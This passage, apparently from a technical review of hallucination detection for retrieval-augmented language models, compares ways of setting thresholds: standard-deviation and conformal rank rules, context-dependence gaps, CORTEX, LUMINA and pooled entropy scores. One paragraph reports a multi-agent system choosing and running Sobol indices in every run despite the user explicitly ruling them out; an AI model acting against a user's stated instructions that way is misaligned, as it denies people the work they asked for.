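In the example, a guaranteed rate of 5% would raise the threshold from 0.42 to 0.56, and the detector would miss many more unsupported sentences.

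Cantelli's inequality also assumes that the true mean and standard deviation are known, but the detector estimates them from perhaps 20 sentences. *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance* (2015) describes a 1984 result by Saw and colleagues that allows for this. It gives an upper limit on how often a new value falls far from the sample mean in either direction. For 20 sentences and k = 2, the limit is 28.6%, compared with 25% when the mean and standard deviation are known.

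The more serious assumption is that supported response sentences have the same distribution of scores as context sentences. "Any distribution" means any shape, but the distribution must be the same for both. Suppose the scores of supported response sentences follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation as those of context sentences, 0.06, but a mean of 0.36, because the model rewords the context. The threshold of 0.42 is then only one standard deviation above their mean, so the false-alarm rate is 16% instead of 2.3%.

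### Ranking the response among the context sentences

The rank rule uses only the order of the scores. For n context sentences, the rank p-value of a response sentence is

p = (1 + number of context scores at least as high as d(r)) / (n + 1).

A low p-value means that few context sentences are as far from their neighbours as the response sentence is. For a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector flags sentences with p ≤ 0.05. With 19 context sentences, a response sentence that scores higher than all of them has p = 1/20 = 0.05, so the detector flags it. If one context sentence scores higher than the response sentence, p is 0.10 and the response sentence passes.

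The rule is valid if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. A supported response sentence is then equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks, so it ranks first one time in 20. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) set out this argument for outlier detection in general in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. The argument requires a reference set free of outliers, but it holds for any distribution and any score. A poor score makes the rule miss more unsupported sentences but does not add false alarms.

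The p-value can never be lower than 1/(n + 1). With 12 context sentences, the minimum is 1/13, or about 0.077, so a detector working at the 5% level could never flag anything, even a sentence about a completely different subject. Real contexts are often near this limit. At 25 tokens a sentence, RAGTruth's average question-answering prompt of 446 tokens has about 18 sentences, one too few. (The standard-deviation rule has the same problem in a less visible form. No guarantee that covers every distribution can go below 1/(n + 1), because the new score might be the one extreme value among n + 1.)

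The guarantee also holds only on average over many contexts. With 19 sentences and a 5% target, the threshold is the highest context score. If the scores are independent draws from one distribution, there is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that all 19 fall in its lowest 90%, so the true false-alarm rate is above 10% in about one context in seven. Bates and colleagues warn that an unlucky reference set can make these p-values systematically wrong for anyone who relies on that set. They developed stricter versions to deal with this, though these detect somewhat less.

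Each context sentence is scored against the rest of the context, so each is compared with a slightly different set. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, point out that leave-one-out p-values are generally approximations with no proof for finite samples. The nearest-sentence distance avoids this problem. If the detector added the response sentence to the pool before scoring the context, all n + 1 sentences would be treated the same way and the ranking argument would hold exactly. The added sentence could only bring a context sentence's nearest neighbour closer, so leaving it out can only raise the context scores and the p-value, which makes false alarms less likely.

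### Comparing with unrelated text

A detector can also take its reference distribution from text unrelated to the context. It might pair the response sentence with contexts from other cases, or shuffle sentences between documents, and record how similar these mismatched pairs are. A response sentence passes if its similarity to its own context is higher than that of, say, 95% of the mismatched pairs.

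*Learning to Choose* (Loachamin-Suntaxi, Lazar and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of this kind, though not to detect unsupported text. In its system, several language-model agents choose and run methods for analysing scientific models. At seven points, the system compares the embeddings of two items, such as a proposed method and the problem description, and at some of these points it blocks the next step if the items are too dissimilar. The similarity thresholds start between 0.25 and 0.35. During a session, they rise when messages match consistently and fall when a problem is harder to match, but a floor keeps them above the level of unrelated text.

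To set the levels, Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues looked at the similarity of unrelated text pairs from the same technical field. This is sensible because two texts full of the same jargon will look somewhat similar whatever they claim. The researchers don't give the significance level or the formula for updating the thresholds. Every floor is exactly 0.10 below its starting value, which suggests that they checked round numbers against the unrelated pairs instead of calculating each floor from those pairs.

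A sentence that passes such a test is probably related to the context, but it may still be unsupported. In one of the paper's own experiments, the user asked for a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input affects a model's output, and explicitly ruled out a common method called Sobol indices. A proposal to use Sobol indices has a lot in common with a request not to use them. In all three runs with the checks switched on, the system chose Sobol indices and ran them, even though in two of these runs the check that compares the method with the problem had blocked one proposal.

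The experiment mainly tested whether the system ran the method it had chosen. It did in all three runs with the checks and in one of the three without them. The checks may therefore help with this, although six runs are very few.

For unsupported text, this rule would work best on answers that belong to a different question. Sinha found that such swapped answers are easy to catch even with a fixed threshold. The rule would miss baseless additions that stay on topic and almost all contradictions. Sentences with shuffled words are an even weaker reference for scores based on token probability, since almost any grammatical sentence is more probable than a jumbled one.

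### Why a response sentence isn't another context sentence

The false-alarm guarantees depend on the assumption that a supported response sentence comes from the same source as the context, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

People usually wrote the context, while a model wrote the response, with its own habits of length and phrasing. This difference matters most for scores based on token probability. The model picked the response's tokens from its own predictions, so they tend to be more probable than tokens someone else wrote. A threshold set from the context's tokens would then be too lenient, and the detector would miss errors.

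Paraphrase has a similar effect on distances. A response sentence often restates a sentence from the context, whereas the sentences of a well-written document don't usually repeat each other. Suppose the context scores all lie between 0.20 and 0.40. A faithful paraphrase might score 0.10, and a near-copy with one wrong figure might score 0.05. Both scores are below every context score, so both sentences get a p-value of 1. The detector raises few false alarms on text like this only because it flags almost nothing.

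Sound inferences, by contrast, can be far from every sentence they rely on. So whether supported text scores higher or lower than the context depends on the task, and even on the individual sentence.

A token's score also depends on its position. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) studied token scores in RAGTruth for four open models. They left the first generated token out of their comparison of supported and unsupported text because its scores differ from those of later tokens whether or not it is supported. They found that entropy separates the first token of an unsupported span from supported tokens with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but the AUROC for later tokens in the span is only slightly above 0.5. A threshold that detects the start of an unsupported span can therefore fail on the tokens that follow.

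Finally, the response depends on the context, which the model read to write it. Hennhöfer and Preisach note that dependent data can still be exchangeable if the dependence is symmetrical, but here it isn't, because the context would have been the same whatever the model wrote. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) gives time series as a standard case where order carries information and the usual guarantee fails. It mentions methods that relax the exchangeability assumption, but these generally require some knowledge of how the new data differ from the reference data. Here, that would mean knowing how supported responses score, which the context was supposed to show.

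A guarantee may hold roughly even if its assumptions are false, and a threshold that adapts to each document could still be better than a fixed one. The theorems can't establish either, because both depend on how the detector performs in practice. One way to make the comparison fairer would be to use supported responses pooled over many cases as the reference.

### Irrelevant and duplicate passages

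The quality of the retrieved passages affects the threshold. In the earlier example, the context has 20 sentences, with a mean distance of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.06, and the detector flags a response sentence at 0.45. In a second version of the example, eight of the 20 sentences are replaced with irrelevant ones that have little in common even with each other, so their distances average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The response and its distance from the nearest context sentence stay the same.

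| Context | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold at k = 2 | Sentence at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages only | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.42 | flagged |
| Two fifths irrelevant | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.62 | passes |

The irrelevant sentences raise the mean, but they raise the standard deviation more, because the context now contains two different groups of sentences. This makes the detector more lenient when the search has gone badly, which is when a model may be more likely to fill gaps from memory.

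The rank rule has the same weakness. In the original context, no sentence scores above 0.45, so the response sentence has p = 1/21, or about 0.048, and the detector flags it at the 5% level. In the mixed context, about six of the eight irrelevant sentences would score above 0.45, so p would rise to about 0.33.

Statistics that resist outliers don't help much here. If the detector uses the median and the median absolute deviation (scaled to match the standard deviation of a normal distribution), the threshold in the mixed context is still about 0.60. They work well when a few values are odd, but not when two fifths are. The detector could instead use only the passage nearest to the response sentence, but if that passage has six sentences, the p-value can't be below 1/7 (about 0.14).

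Duplicates can have the opposite effect. Search systems often return the same text more than once, for example because two websites carry the same article or because passages overlap. If nearly every context sentence has a near-copy elsewhere in the context, the distances might average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The threshold would then be 0.11, and the detector would flag a good paraphrase with a distance of 0.20.

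Duplicates lower the threshold only when there are many of them. If only half the original sentences had exact copies, their distances would be zero and the others would still average 0.30. The mean would fall to 0.15, but the standard deviation would rise to about 0.16, so the threshold would rise slightly, to 0.46. Removing duplicates before scoring is an easy fix, although deciding what counts as a near-copy requires another threshold.

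### False alarms over a whole answer

A 5% false-alarm rate per sentence is much higher per answer. If a fully supported answer has 12 sentences and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

The errors aren't quite independent, because the same context sets the threshold for all 12 response sentences. Bates and colleagues showed that the rank p-values of two supported items that share a reference set of size n have a correlation of 1/(n + 2). With 19 context sentences, the correlation is only about 0.05, but its effect accumulates over the 12 sentences. The detector raises a false alarm whenever a response sentence has the highest of all 31 scores. If all 31 are exchangeable, the probability of this is 12/31, or 39%.

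Bringing the figure down to 5% per answer with the same rule would require 228 context sentences, since 12/(228 + 12) = 5%. The standard-deviation rule could aim for about 0.42% per sentence (5% divided by 12). That requires k = 2.64 if the scores are normal and about 15.5 if nothing is known about their distribution. At k = 15.5, the threshold in the original example would be 1.23. Cosine distance only reaches 1 when two embeddings are at right angles, so in practice the detector would flag nothing.

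Someone who wants a useful list of suspicious sentences might care more about the share of flags that are wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected value of this share. It sorts the p-values of the m sentences, finds the largest k for which the kth lowest p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k sentences with the lowest p-values. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains why this still works when all the sentences share one reference set. Their p-values are positively dependent, and the procedure remains valid under that form of dependence.

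A short context, however, limits how few sentences the procedure can flag. With 12 response sentences, 19 context sentences and a target of α = 5%, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05, and kα/m only reaches 0.05 when k = 12. The procedure therefore flags the whole answer if every response sentence scores above every context sentence, and otherwise flags nothing. At a target of 20%, it can flag as few as three sentences, but only if all three score above every context sentence.

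Combining the p-values into a single verdict on the answer is also risky. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine them, assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues proved that it raises too many false alarms when the p-values share a reference set. With three times as many test items as reference items, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5%. For 12 response sentences and 19 context sentences, their large-sample formula gives about 10%.

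### How labels come back in

The user has to choose k or the significance level. A significance level of 5% has a clear meaning if the assumptions hold, but k has one only if the shape of the distribution is known. Trying several values of k and keeping the best requires labels. Li and colleagues note that the detectors they review all compare their scores with an empirical threshold, meaning one chosen from data.

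*Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that breaks a text into simple facts, arranges them in a graph, and checks them against other answers that the model gives. "Zero-resource" means that it consults no outside documents. To set a threshold, the researchers calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores over a whole data set, then choose the value of μ + kσ, with k between 0 and 3, that gives the best final result. The formula resembles the standard-deviation rule, but choosing k this way requires labels, which come from the same examples that the paper reports results on. The mean and standard deviation also come from the whole data set rather than a single context.

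The permitted range may also have affected the comparison with other methods. Fang and colleagues tested on WikiBio, where they count only 12 of the 238 texts as error-free. Flagging every text would therefore have given an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 97.4%. Three of the rival methods give higher scores to more suspicious text, so a threshold at or above the mean would flag at most about half of the texts if the scores are spread evenly around it. Even if every flag were right, this would limit F1 to about 69%. The three methods scored 60.2%, 66.7% and 71.0%. Fang and colleagues' own method scored 90.7%, but it gives lower scores to more suspicious text, so it could have flagged more than half of the texts under the same range.

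*A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) also starts from a mean and standard deviation. Its detector measures how many standard deviations the Fiedler value of the model's last layer, a measure of how well connected a graph is, lies above a baseline. The paper then optimises a separate cut-off for each subject area. The detector was right on 88.75% of 80 test items, compared with 62.5% for calling every item factual. The paper concludes that thresholds based on variance are insufficient, because errors of meaning often stayed within the normal range for factual text on its main measures, while errors of logic clearly stood out.

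### Direct tests

No published study appears to have computed a threshold from each case's own context and then measured false alarms and misses on labelled unsupported text. RAGTruth would allow such a test. For now, support for setting thresholds this way rests on statistical arguments and results for related methods.

The closest related method, *Ask a Local*, uses several small language models, each specialised in one language, to find words with high surprise scores under the relevant model. These scores aren't on the same scale across models, so the method adjusts each model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the words of the question. This is a kind of context calibration because it assumes the question contains no hallucinations. The method leaves out up to five tokens at the start of the question, since the first few often have unusually high scores.

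The cut-off is the answer's mean score plus a tuned number of standard deviations, and a language model extends each flagged word to a full span. On labelled English examples, the best number between 0 and 2 was 0.016. This puts the cut-off almost at the mean, so about half the words in a typical answer would exceed it. Some words in a fully supported answer would exceed it too, because some scores must be above average unless all are equal.

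The test covered 14 languages and measured the overlap between the flagged text and the spans that people had marked, where 1 is a perfect match. The average was about 0.31, hardly better than the 0.3 or so from marking every word as hallucinated, and ranged from 0.13 for Mandarin to 0.42 for Italian. The method's confidence scores did contain some information, since their average rank correlation with the human annotations was about 0.26, compared with 0 for marking everything. The test is only indirect evidence about RAG, because the answers were generated without retrieved passages and the annotators marked factual errors.

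## The view that supported text depends on its context

On a rival view, support should be judged by how much the context raises a text's probability, not by how closely the text resembles the context. In the earlier sales example, a sentence with a wrong figure (82 million dollars instead of 28 million) is closer to the report than the sound conclusion that the business shrank by nearly a third. But a language model should give that conclusion a much higher probability with the report than without it. The figure 82 should become less likely, because the report makes 28 the obvious continuation.

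On this view, supported text depends on its context. A detector tests for this dependence by keeping the output fixed, removing the context and measuring how far the output's probability falls. A large fall suggests that the context supports the text. If the probability barely changes, the text probably came from the model's memory or from general patterns of language. The probabilities come from a scorer, which can be any language model that provides them, including one that didn't write the output.

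### Four earlier scores

*Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2021) treats a summary as having two causes, the source document and the "language prior", which is what the model has learned about how texts usually go. The prior supplies the grammar, but also plausible details that the source lacks. The paper's score, CoCo, is meant to isolate the effect of the source. It takes the probability of each important word given the full source, subtracts the word's probability when the relevant parts of the source are masked, and averages the differences.

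In their example, an article reports that Tiger Woods practised at Augusta on Monday, and a summary calls him "The American". The difference was 0.63 for "Monday" and 0.41 for "Augusta", but only 0.03 for "American", a true description that isn't in the article.

In *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model*, Jia, Ren and colleagues (2023) combined three measurements into a score called FFLM: how much the document raises the probability of the summary, how much the summary raises the probability of the document, and how much the summary's probability rises when the model sees a copy of it alongside the document. A consistent summary should gain little from the copy, because the document already makes it likely. With a model of 7 billion parameters, FFLM classified summaries more accurately than ChatGPT on five of six data sets. Despite the term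 "zero-shot" in the title, Jia and colleagues tuned the weights of the three parts for this test on labelled validation sets.

*Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation* (Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to dialogue. Its metric, PMI-Faith, is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability with the document and its probability without it, where both probabilities are conditioned on the earlier conversation. On a benchmark of 11,059 responses, PMI-Faith had an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.796 for BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the response and the document.

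*ConSens* (Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) used the ratio of the answer's perplexities with and without the context, where perplexity is a measure that rises as text becomes less likely. The method left out words such as "the" and "it", and any word that also appeared in the question, because the context hardly affects them. In three tests it had AUROCs of 0.92, 0.93 and 0.88, compared with 0.62, 0.68 and 0.76 for the cosine similarity between answer and context.

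This is evidence that dependence is more than resemblance, but the comparison used a somewhat weak measure of resemblance. Vankov and colleagues turned each context into a single embedding. In the second test they kept the answer the same and removed only the two sentences it relied on, which would barely change the embedding of a whole abstract. Measuring the distance from the answer to the nearest sentence in the context might have worked better.

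### The gap

Bouke's detector applies the same contrast to each sentence of an answer. For a sentence y of n tokens, a question q and a context c,

gap(y) = (1/n) Σₜ [log p(yₜ | q, c, earlier answer) − log p(yₜ | q, earlier answer)],

where "earlier answer" means every token of the answer before yₜ. A high gap is a sign of support, so the suspicion score is the gap with its sign reversed.

Suppose the tokens of one sentence have a mean log-probability of −1.2 with the context and −2.9 without it. The gap of 1.7 means that the context makes each token about 5.5 times as likely on average. Another sentence has a mean of −1.1 with the context and −1.2 without it, a gap of only 0.1, so the context contributed almost nothing to it. A detector that used only the probability with the context would rate this second sentence as less suspect than the first, because its mean is slightly higher.

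Multiplied by n, the gap is the pointwise mutual information between the sentence and the context, given the question and the earlier answer:

log [p(y, c) / (p(y) p(c))] = log [p(y | c) / p(y)].

This is zero when the sentence and the context are independent, positive when each makes the other more likely, and negative when each makes the other less likely.

Averaging over tokens can still hide a small error. Suppose the scorer gives "28" a probability of 0.9 and "82" a probability of 0.001 with the sales report, and gives each 0.01 without it. The gap for that token is 4.5 if the answer has the right figure and −2.3 if it has the wrong one. But in a sentence of 20 tokens, the two averages differ by only 0.34 if nothing else changes.

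A second version removes one passage at a time instead of the whole context:

drop(y) = the largest value, over passages k, of (1/n) Σₜ [log p(yₜ | q, c, earlier answer) − log p(yₜ | q, c without k, earlier answer)].

The passage whose removal causes the largest drop is a candidate source for the sentence, and a reader can check it. In Bouke's study, three annotators judged 120 of these candidates for supported sentences and found that 58% fully supported the sentence and 82.5% supported it at least partly. On RAGTruth, the largest drop detected unsupported text slightly less well than the gap, with an AUROC of about 0.71 compared with 0.745. Removing passages one by one therefore mainly helps to find the source, and detection needs only two scoring passes.

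### Tests on three benchmarks

Bouke tested the gap on 600 answers from RAGTruth (half of them with errors), 884 meeting summaries from TofuEval, and 598 answers from RAGBench, a question-answering benchmark that pools six domains. All the sentences from one source document went into either the development data or the test data, so that a trained detector could not do well by recognising documents it had already seen. Bouke used six scorers of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the RAGTruth answers, none of which the scorers had generated. On the other two benchmarks, Bouke used only the 14-billion-parameter scorer.

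On RAGTruth, the gap had an AUROC of 0.717 to 0.745, depending on the scorer, compared with 0.597 to 0.666 for perplexity and about 0.55 for sentence length. The table compares the gap with other methods, using the largest scorer.

| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, no training | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Gap, drops, perplexity and length, with a trained classifier | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
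| Entailment model, passage by passage | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| MiniCheck, a trained fact-checking model | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Judge model, prompted for each sentence | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

Labels added little to this signal. Training a classifier on the development data, with several extra features, raised the AUROC by 0.011 to 0.031. The judge did much better on all three benchmarks, although Bouke only prompted it. An ordinary entailment model was slightly worse than the gap on RAGTruth and slightly better on the other two, so measuring dependence has no clear advantage over checking directly whether the answer follows from a passage.

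A detector with an AUROC of 0.745 raises many false alarms. If scores are again normal with equal spread, a detector that catches 80% of unsupported sentences would also flag about 46% of supported ones, compared with about 26% for the judge. Unsupported sentences made up 13% of the RAGTruth test data, so only about one in five flagged sentences would be unsupported. Bouke recommends using the detector to decide what to review first and advises against using it to block text automatically.

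One result does favour this view over resemblance. The trained combination detected contradictions about as well as baseless additions, with AUROCs of 0.777 and 0.770. This may be partly because the combination includes perplexity, since a wrong figure is often an unlikely token.

### Sentences, whole answers and cost

ConSens and PMI-Faith score a whole answer. To test the effect of scoring this way, Bouke replaced each sentence's gap with the average gap of its answer. The AUROC for finding unsupported sentences fell from 0.745 to 0.690 on RAGTruth, from 0.700 to 0.668 on TofuEval and from 0.603 to 0.535 on RAGBench.

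Scoring each sentence separately also helps to find answers that contain an error anywhere. Suppose an answer has nine sentences with a gap of 1.7 and one with a gap of 0.1. Its average is 1.54, which is higher than that of a fully supported answer whose sentences all have a gap of 1.4. Ranking by the lowest sentence gap puts the two answers in the right order. On RAGTruth, ranking answers by their lowest gap instead of their average raised the AUROC from 0.736 to 0.814. The improvement on TofuEval was similar, but on RAGBench it was too small to distinguish from chance.

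The gap also takes little computation. With the smallest scorer, it needs about 429 billion arithmetic operations per sentence, roughly one forty-seventh of the judge's 20,376 billion, and has an AUROC of 0.717. The largest scorer reached 0.745. Bouke's estimate scales with the size of the model, so the same two passes with that scorer should take about 4,000 billion operations, a fifth of the judge's total. MiniCheck scored 0.831 with only 717 billion. Saving computation is therefore a good reason to choose the gap over a judge model, but not over a small trained checker, unless no suitable checker exists.

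### Memory, priming and duplicated evidence

A sentence can depend on its context without being supported by it, or be supported without depending on it. The first two rows of the table below are the sentences from the earlier example, and the other two show how the gap can be misleading. The detector flags any sentence whose gap is below the threshold of 0.8.

| Sentence | With context | Without context | Gap | Outcome |
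|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by a passage | −1.2 | −2.9 | 1.7 | rightly passes |
| Unsupported, from memory | −1.1 | −1.2 | 0.1 | rightly flagged |
| Supported, but the scorer already knows it | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 | wrongly flagged |
| Unsupported, but on the context's topic | −1.5 | −2.7 | 1.2 | wrongly passes |

The third row might be a sentence that names Canberra as the capital of Australia, with a passage that confirms it. The scorer can predict the name without the passage, so removing the passage barely changes the name's probability. Stock phrases such as "Here is a summary of the article" have the same problem, since they are about equally likely in any context.

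Bouke attributes the low scores on RAGBench to memory, because many answers there are facts that a scorer may know. This is plausible, but the study did not isolate the effect. The trained checkers, which do not rely on a change in probability, also scored only about 0.65 there. RAGBench also has the longest contexts, and the length limits cut off part of the text in 23% of cases. The question-answering format does not explain the low scores, because the trained combination reached 0.800 on RAGTruth's questions.

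If memory is the problem, larger scorers should do worse, because they have memorised more. The evidence is mixed. When Vankov and colleagues replaced a scorer of 1 billion parameters with one of 70 billion, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.82 in the test with several retrieved documents but hardly changed in the other two tests. In the only family that Bouke tested at three sizes, the larger scorers did better than the smaller ones on RAGTruth.

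The table's last row is a case of priming, in which the topic of the context makes related claims more likely whether or not the context supports them. A restaurant record that lists takeout makes "delivery" more likely than it would be without the record. Mixed-up details from the context could be even harder to detect. If an answer mixes up the sales figures as 40, 28 and 35 million dollars, the context may still raise the probability of each figure, because all three appear in the report.

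Duplicated evidence affects only the version that removes one passage at a time. If two passages state the same fact and one is removed, the other still supports the sentence, so the drop may be only 0.1 even though removing the whole context gives a gap of 1.7. The drop can also be small for a sentence that combines facts from several passages, because each passage accounts for only part of its probability. Removing the whole context at once avoids both problems, so near-copies don't distort the gap, although they can distort a threshold based on distances within the context.

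### Evidence absorbed through the answer

The gap can also be small for supported sentences that are inferred from earlier ones, because each token's probability depends on the preceding part of the answer as well as on the context. Suppose an answer says, "The lease began in March 2021 and runs for three years. It therefore ends in March 2024." The documents make the first sentence much more likely. The second follows from the first, so the scorer can predict it without the documents. Its gap will be small even though the documents support it.

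Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, tackle this problem with hidden states. A scorer reads the same answer with and without the retrieved documents, and the method records the change in the last layer's hidden state for each token i:

Δhᵢ = hᵢ(with documents) − hᵢ(without documents).

It then subtracts the changes in earlier answer tokens, weighted by the attention αᵢⱼ that token i pays to each:

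cᵢ = Δhᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Δhⱼ, over earlier answer tokens j.

Suppose each change were one number instead of a long list. The final date in the lease answer might have a change of 0.3 and put an attention weight of 0.8 on a start date with a change of 2.0. The residual c would be 0.3 − 1.6 = −1.3. If the start date were invented, its change might be 0.2, and the residual would be 0.3 − 0.16 = 0.14. The final date's change is the same in both cases, but the residual shows whether the start date it builds on came from the documents.

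CORTEX passes Δh and c to a small classifier, which needs token-by-token labels for training. Doing without these labels would be hard because Δh is a list of numbers with no obvious direction, unlike the gap, which is a single number that should be higher for supported text. Furumai and colleagues trained the classifier on 4,530 labelled answers from the question-answering part of RAGTruth, and they list the need for token-by-token labels as a limitation of the method.

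With Qwen3-8B as the scorer, Δh alone had a token-level AUROC of 0.907 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.473. Adding the residual raised these to 0.916 and 0.534. A final smoothing step, which favours runs of tokens with the same label, raised them to 0.937 and 0.594. Smoothing also improved two rival detectors, but CORTEX outperformed both before any smoothing, so the comparison with and without documents seems to improve detection.

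### Random documents instead of none

Removing the whole context can leave a prompt that asks for a summary of a missing article. A sensible continuation is to ask for the article, so every sentence of a summary looks unlikely, whether or not the article supports it. Xie and colleagues warned that an empty source can push a summarisation model's probabilities towards zero for all tokens, so they masked only the relevant parts. Hiding whole sentences worked better than hiding the entire document on all three of their data sets.

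LUMINA, a detector from Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), replaces the real documents in the prompt with random ones from another item in the data set, keeping the prompt's usual form. For each token of the answer, it compares the model's next-token probabilities under the real and the random documents, using the maximum mean discrepancy over token embeddings. LUMINA treats a large discrepancy as heavy use of the context. The choice of random documents barely affected the results, which had a standard deviation below 0.0025 across five choices.

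LUMINA also estimates how much the model relied on memory. It reads a provisional prediction from each layer and checks how late the final prediction emerges, on the theory that late changes mean the model is adding its own knowledge. The score for each token is

0.5 × (use of memory) − 0.5 × (use of context),

and the score for an answer is the average over its tokens.

On RAGTruth, the AUROC was between 0.745 and 0.857 across four models. On HalluRAG, a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia, it was between 0.915 and 0.990 across three models. The HalluRAG figures are less certain than they look because the test set was probably small. Judging by the precision and recall that Yeh and colleagues report, it had about 80 answers per model, of which only 10 to 20 were unsupported.

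The context part of the score measures how much the documents change the model's predictions, regardless of which token the answer contains. If the sales report moves nearly all the probability to "28" but the answer contains "82", the discrepancy is large and counts as good use of the context. The gap doesn't have this weakness. In Bouke's tests, two features that compare whole distributions in a similar way had AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.61, well below the gap's 0.745.

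LUMINA has particular trouble with summaries. Yeh and colleagues had GPT-5 classify 50 errors that LUMINA missed, and it attributed 64% of them to low scores on summaries. In the examples they read themselves, the summary contradicted its article but otherwise followed it closely, which kept the average score low. Poor retrieval also caused false alarms. When the retrieved documents are irrelevant, replacing them has little effect, so LUMINA can flag even an honest "unable to answer".

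LUMINA's score involves no training on labels. Yeh and colleagues used equal weights by default and checked them on labelled RAGTruth data, where a different balance would have been slightly better for two of the four models. They report precision and recall at the threshold that gives the highest F1 score, and finding that threshold requires labels.

### Zero as a threshold

Bouke's threshold also came from labelled data, although the score itself needs no labels. Zero is the obvious threshold to use without labels, because it means that the context makes no difference to the text. Nandwani and colleagues treat a positive value as a sign that the document supports the response, and Vankov and colleagues treat values around and below zero as a sign that the context is not contributing.

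The ConSens scale runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the answer's perplexity is the same with and without the context. Answers that ChatGPT wrote from a passage averaged 0.83, and the middle 90% ranged from 0.67 to 1. Answers it wrote without the passage averaged −0.34, but their range reached 0.45. When Vankov and colleagues removed the two sentences that an answer relied on, the average was still 0.27. A threshold of zero would therefore have raised few false alarms in these tests, but it would have missed many answers whose evidence had been removed.

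The threshold that Nandwani and colleagues chose using labelled data was also well above zero. They report it on a rescaled range, but on the original scale, where the development data ran from −2.07 to 4.33, it is about +1.35. They chose it to maximise F1 for finding fully supported responses, which made up only 23% of the benchmark, and a different goal might have given a lower threshold. But priming would raise the best threshold above zero in any case, because unsupported text usually shares its topic with the context.

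A negative gap means that the context made the text less likely. For the sentence "David Baker is a biochemist and computational biologist", the ConSens score was about −0.9 when the context described a footballer of the same name. Zero could therefore serve as a strict threshold for obvious conflicts, but single sentences would probably cross it by chance more often than whole answers, because their averages are noisier.

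The detector could also set the threshold from the context's own sentences, by measuring the gap for each sentence with and without the rest of the context. That threshold would probably be too low, because responses restate context sentences more often than context sentences restate each other. Nearly every response would then look well supported.

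## The view that a larger unlabelled reference is needed

A single context often has too few sentences to set a strict threshold, and a model's responses differ from those sentences in wording and length. Another view is that a larger reference would solve both problems. The reference could be several hundred outputs from the same model, which share its typical phrasing, or a large body of trusted text, such as a country's regulations. Neither option requires anyone to find and label examples of unsupported text.

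One drawback of a larger reference is that the threshold no longer adapts to each context, so a difficult document gets the same cut-off as an easy one. Another is that a reference built from a model's own outputs includes unsupported text. How much harm this does depends on the score and on whether the aim is to rank outputs or to set a threshold.

### Pooling the entropies of many answers

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called the Calibrated Entropy Score. It looks for wrong answers to questions, with or without an accompanying passage, and needs only the probabilities from a single run of the model.

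To build the reference, they have the model answer several hundred questions, record the entropy at every token, and pool the values across all answers. The reference curve F₀(z) is the share of pooled tokens with an entropy of z or less. The version with labels uses a judge to remove wrong answers before pooling, while the version without labels keeps every answer.

For a new answer, the detector finds the mean and the maximum of the token entropies, looks up both on the curve, and combines the results:

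score = √(F₀(mean) · F₀(max)).

Suppose 80% of the pooled tokens have an entropy of 0.4 or less, and 99% have an entropy of 2.0 or less. An answer with a mean of 0.4 and a maximum of 2.0 scores √(0.80 × 0.99) = 0.89. A more confident answer, with a mean of 0.1 and a maximum of 0.7, would score √(0.55 × 0.88) = 0.70 if 55% of the pooled tokens were at or below 0.1 and 88% were at or below 0.7. The maximum is useful because one very uncertain token, such as the year in an invented date, can have little effect on the mean.

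The curve puts every score between 0 and 1, and Villani and colleagues argue that this makes scores comparable across models and tasks without a new threshold. But the scores to expect from a supported answer also depend on its length. If its tokens are independent draws from the reference, F₀(max) averages m/(m + 1) for an answer of m tokens, which is 0.83 for five tokens and 0.99 for 100. F₀(mean) varies less among long answers than among short ones. The same score can therefore be typical at one length and unusual at another.

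### Independence and the error bounds

The theory behind the score assumes that, for an answer of a given length, the entropies of supported text are independent draws from a single distribution. Villani and colleagues checked the independence by correlating each token's entropy with the next token's in 18,705 answers. The median correlation was only 0.061, and about 80% of the answers fell within the range expected of independent tokens.

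This is weaker support than it sounds. The range is ±1.96/√m, or ±0.62 for an answer of ten tokens, so a short answer's correlation can easily fall within it even if its tokens are related. The check also can't detect differences between whole answers. If a hard question raises every entropy in its answer by the same amount, the correlation between neighbouring tokens stays the same. Snel and Oh found that the first token of a response has unusual scores whether or not the text is supported.

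If the assumption does hold, the reference curve is easy to estimate. With L supported answers,

P(largest error in the curve ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Lε²).

For an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence, 738 answers are enough, even if each is only one token. The bound depends on the number of tokens, so about 74 answers of ten tokens each would also be enough.

The bound on false alarms is much less useful for short answers. If the threshold corresponds to a mean entropy g above the average for supported text, then

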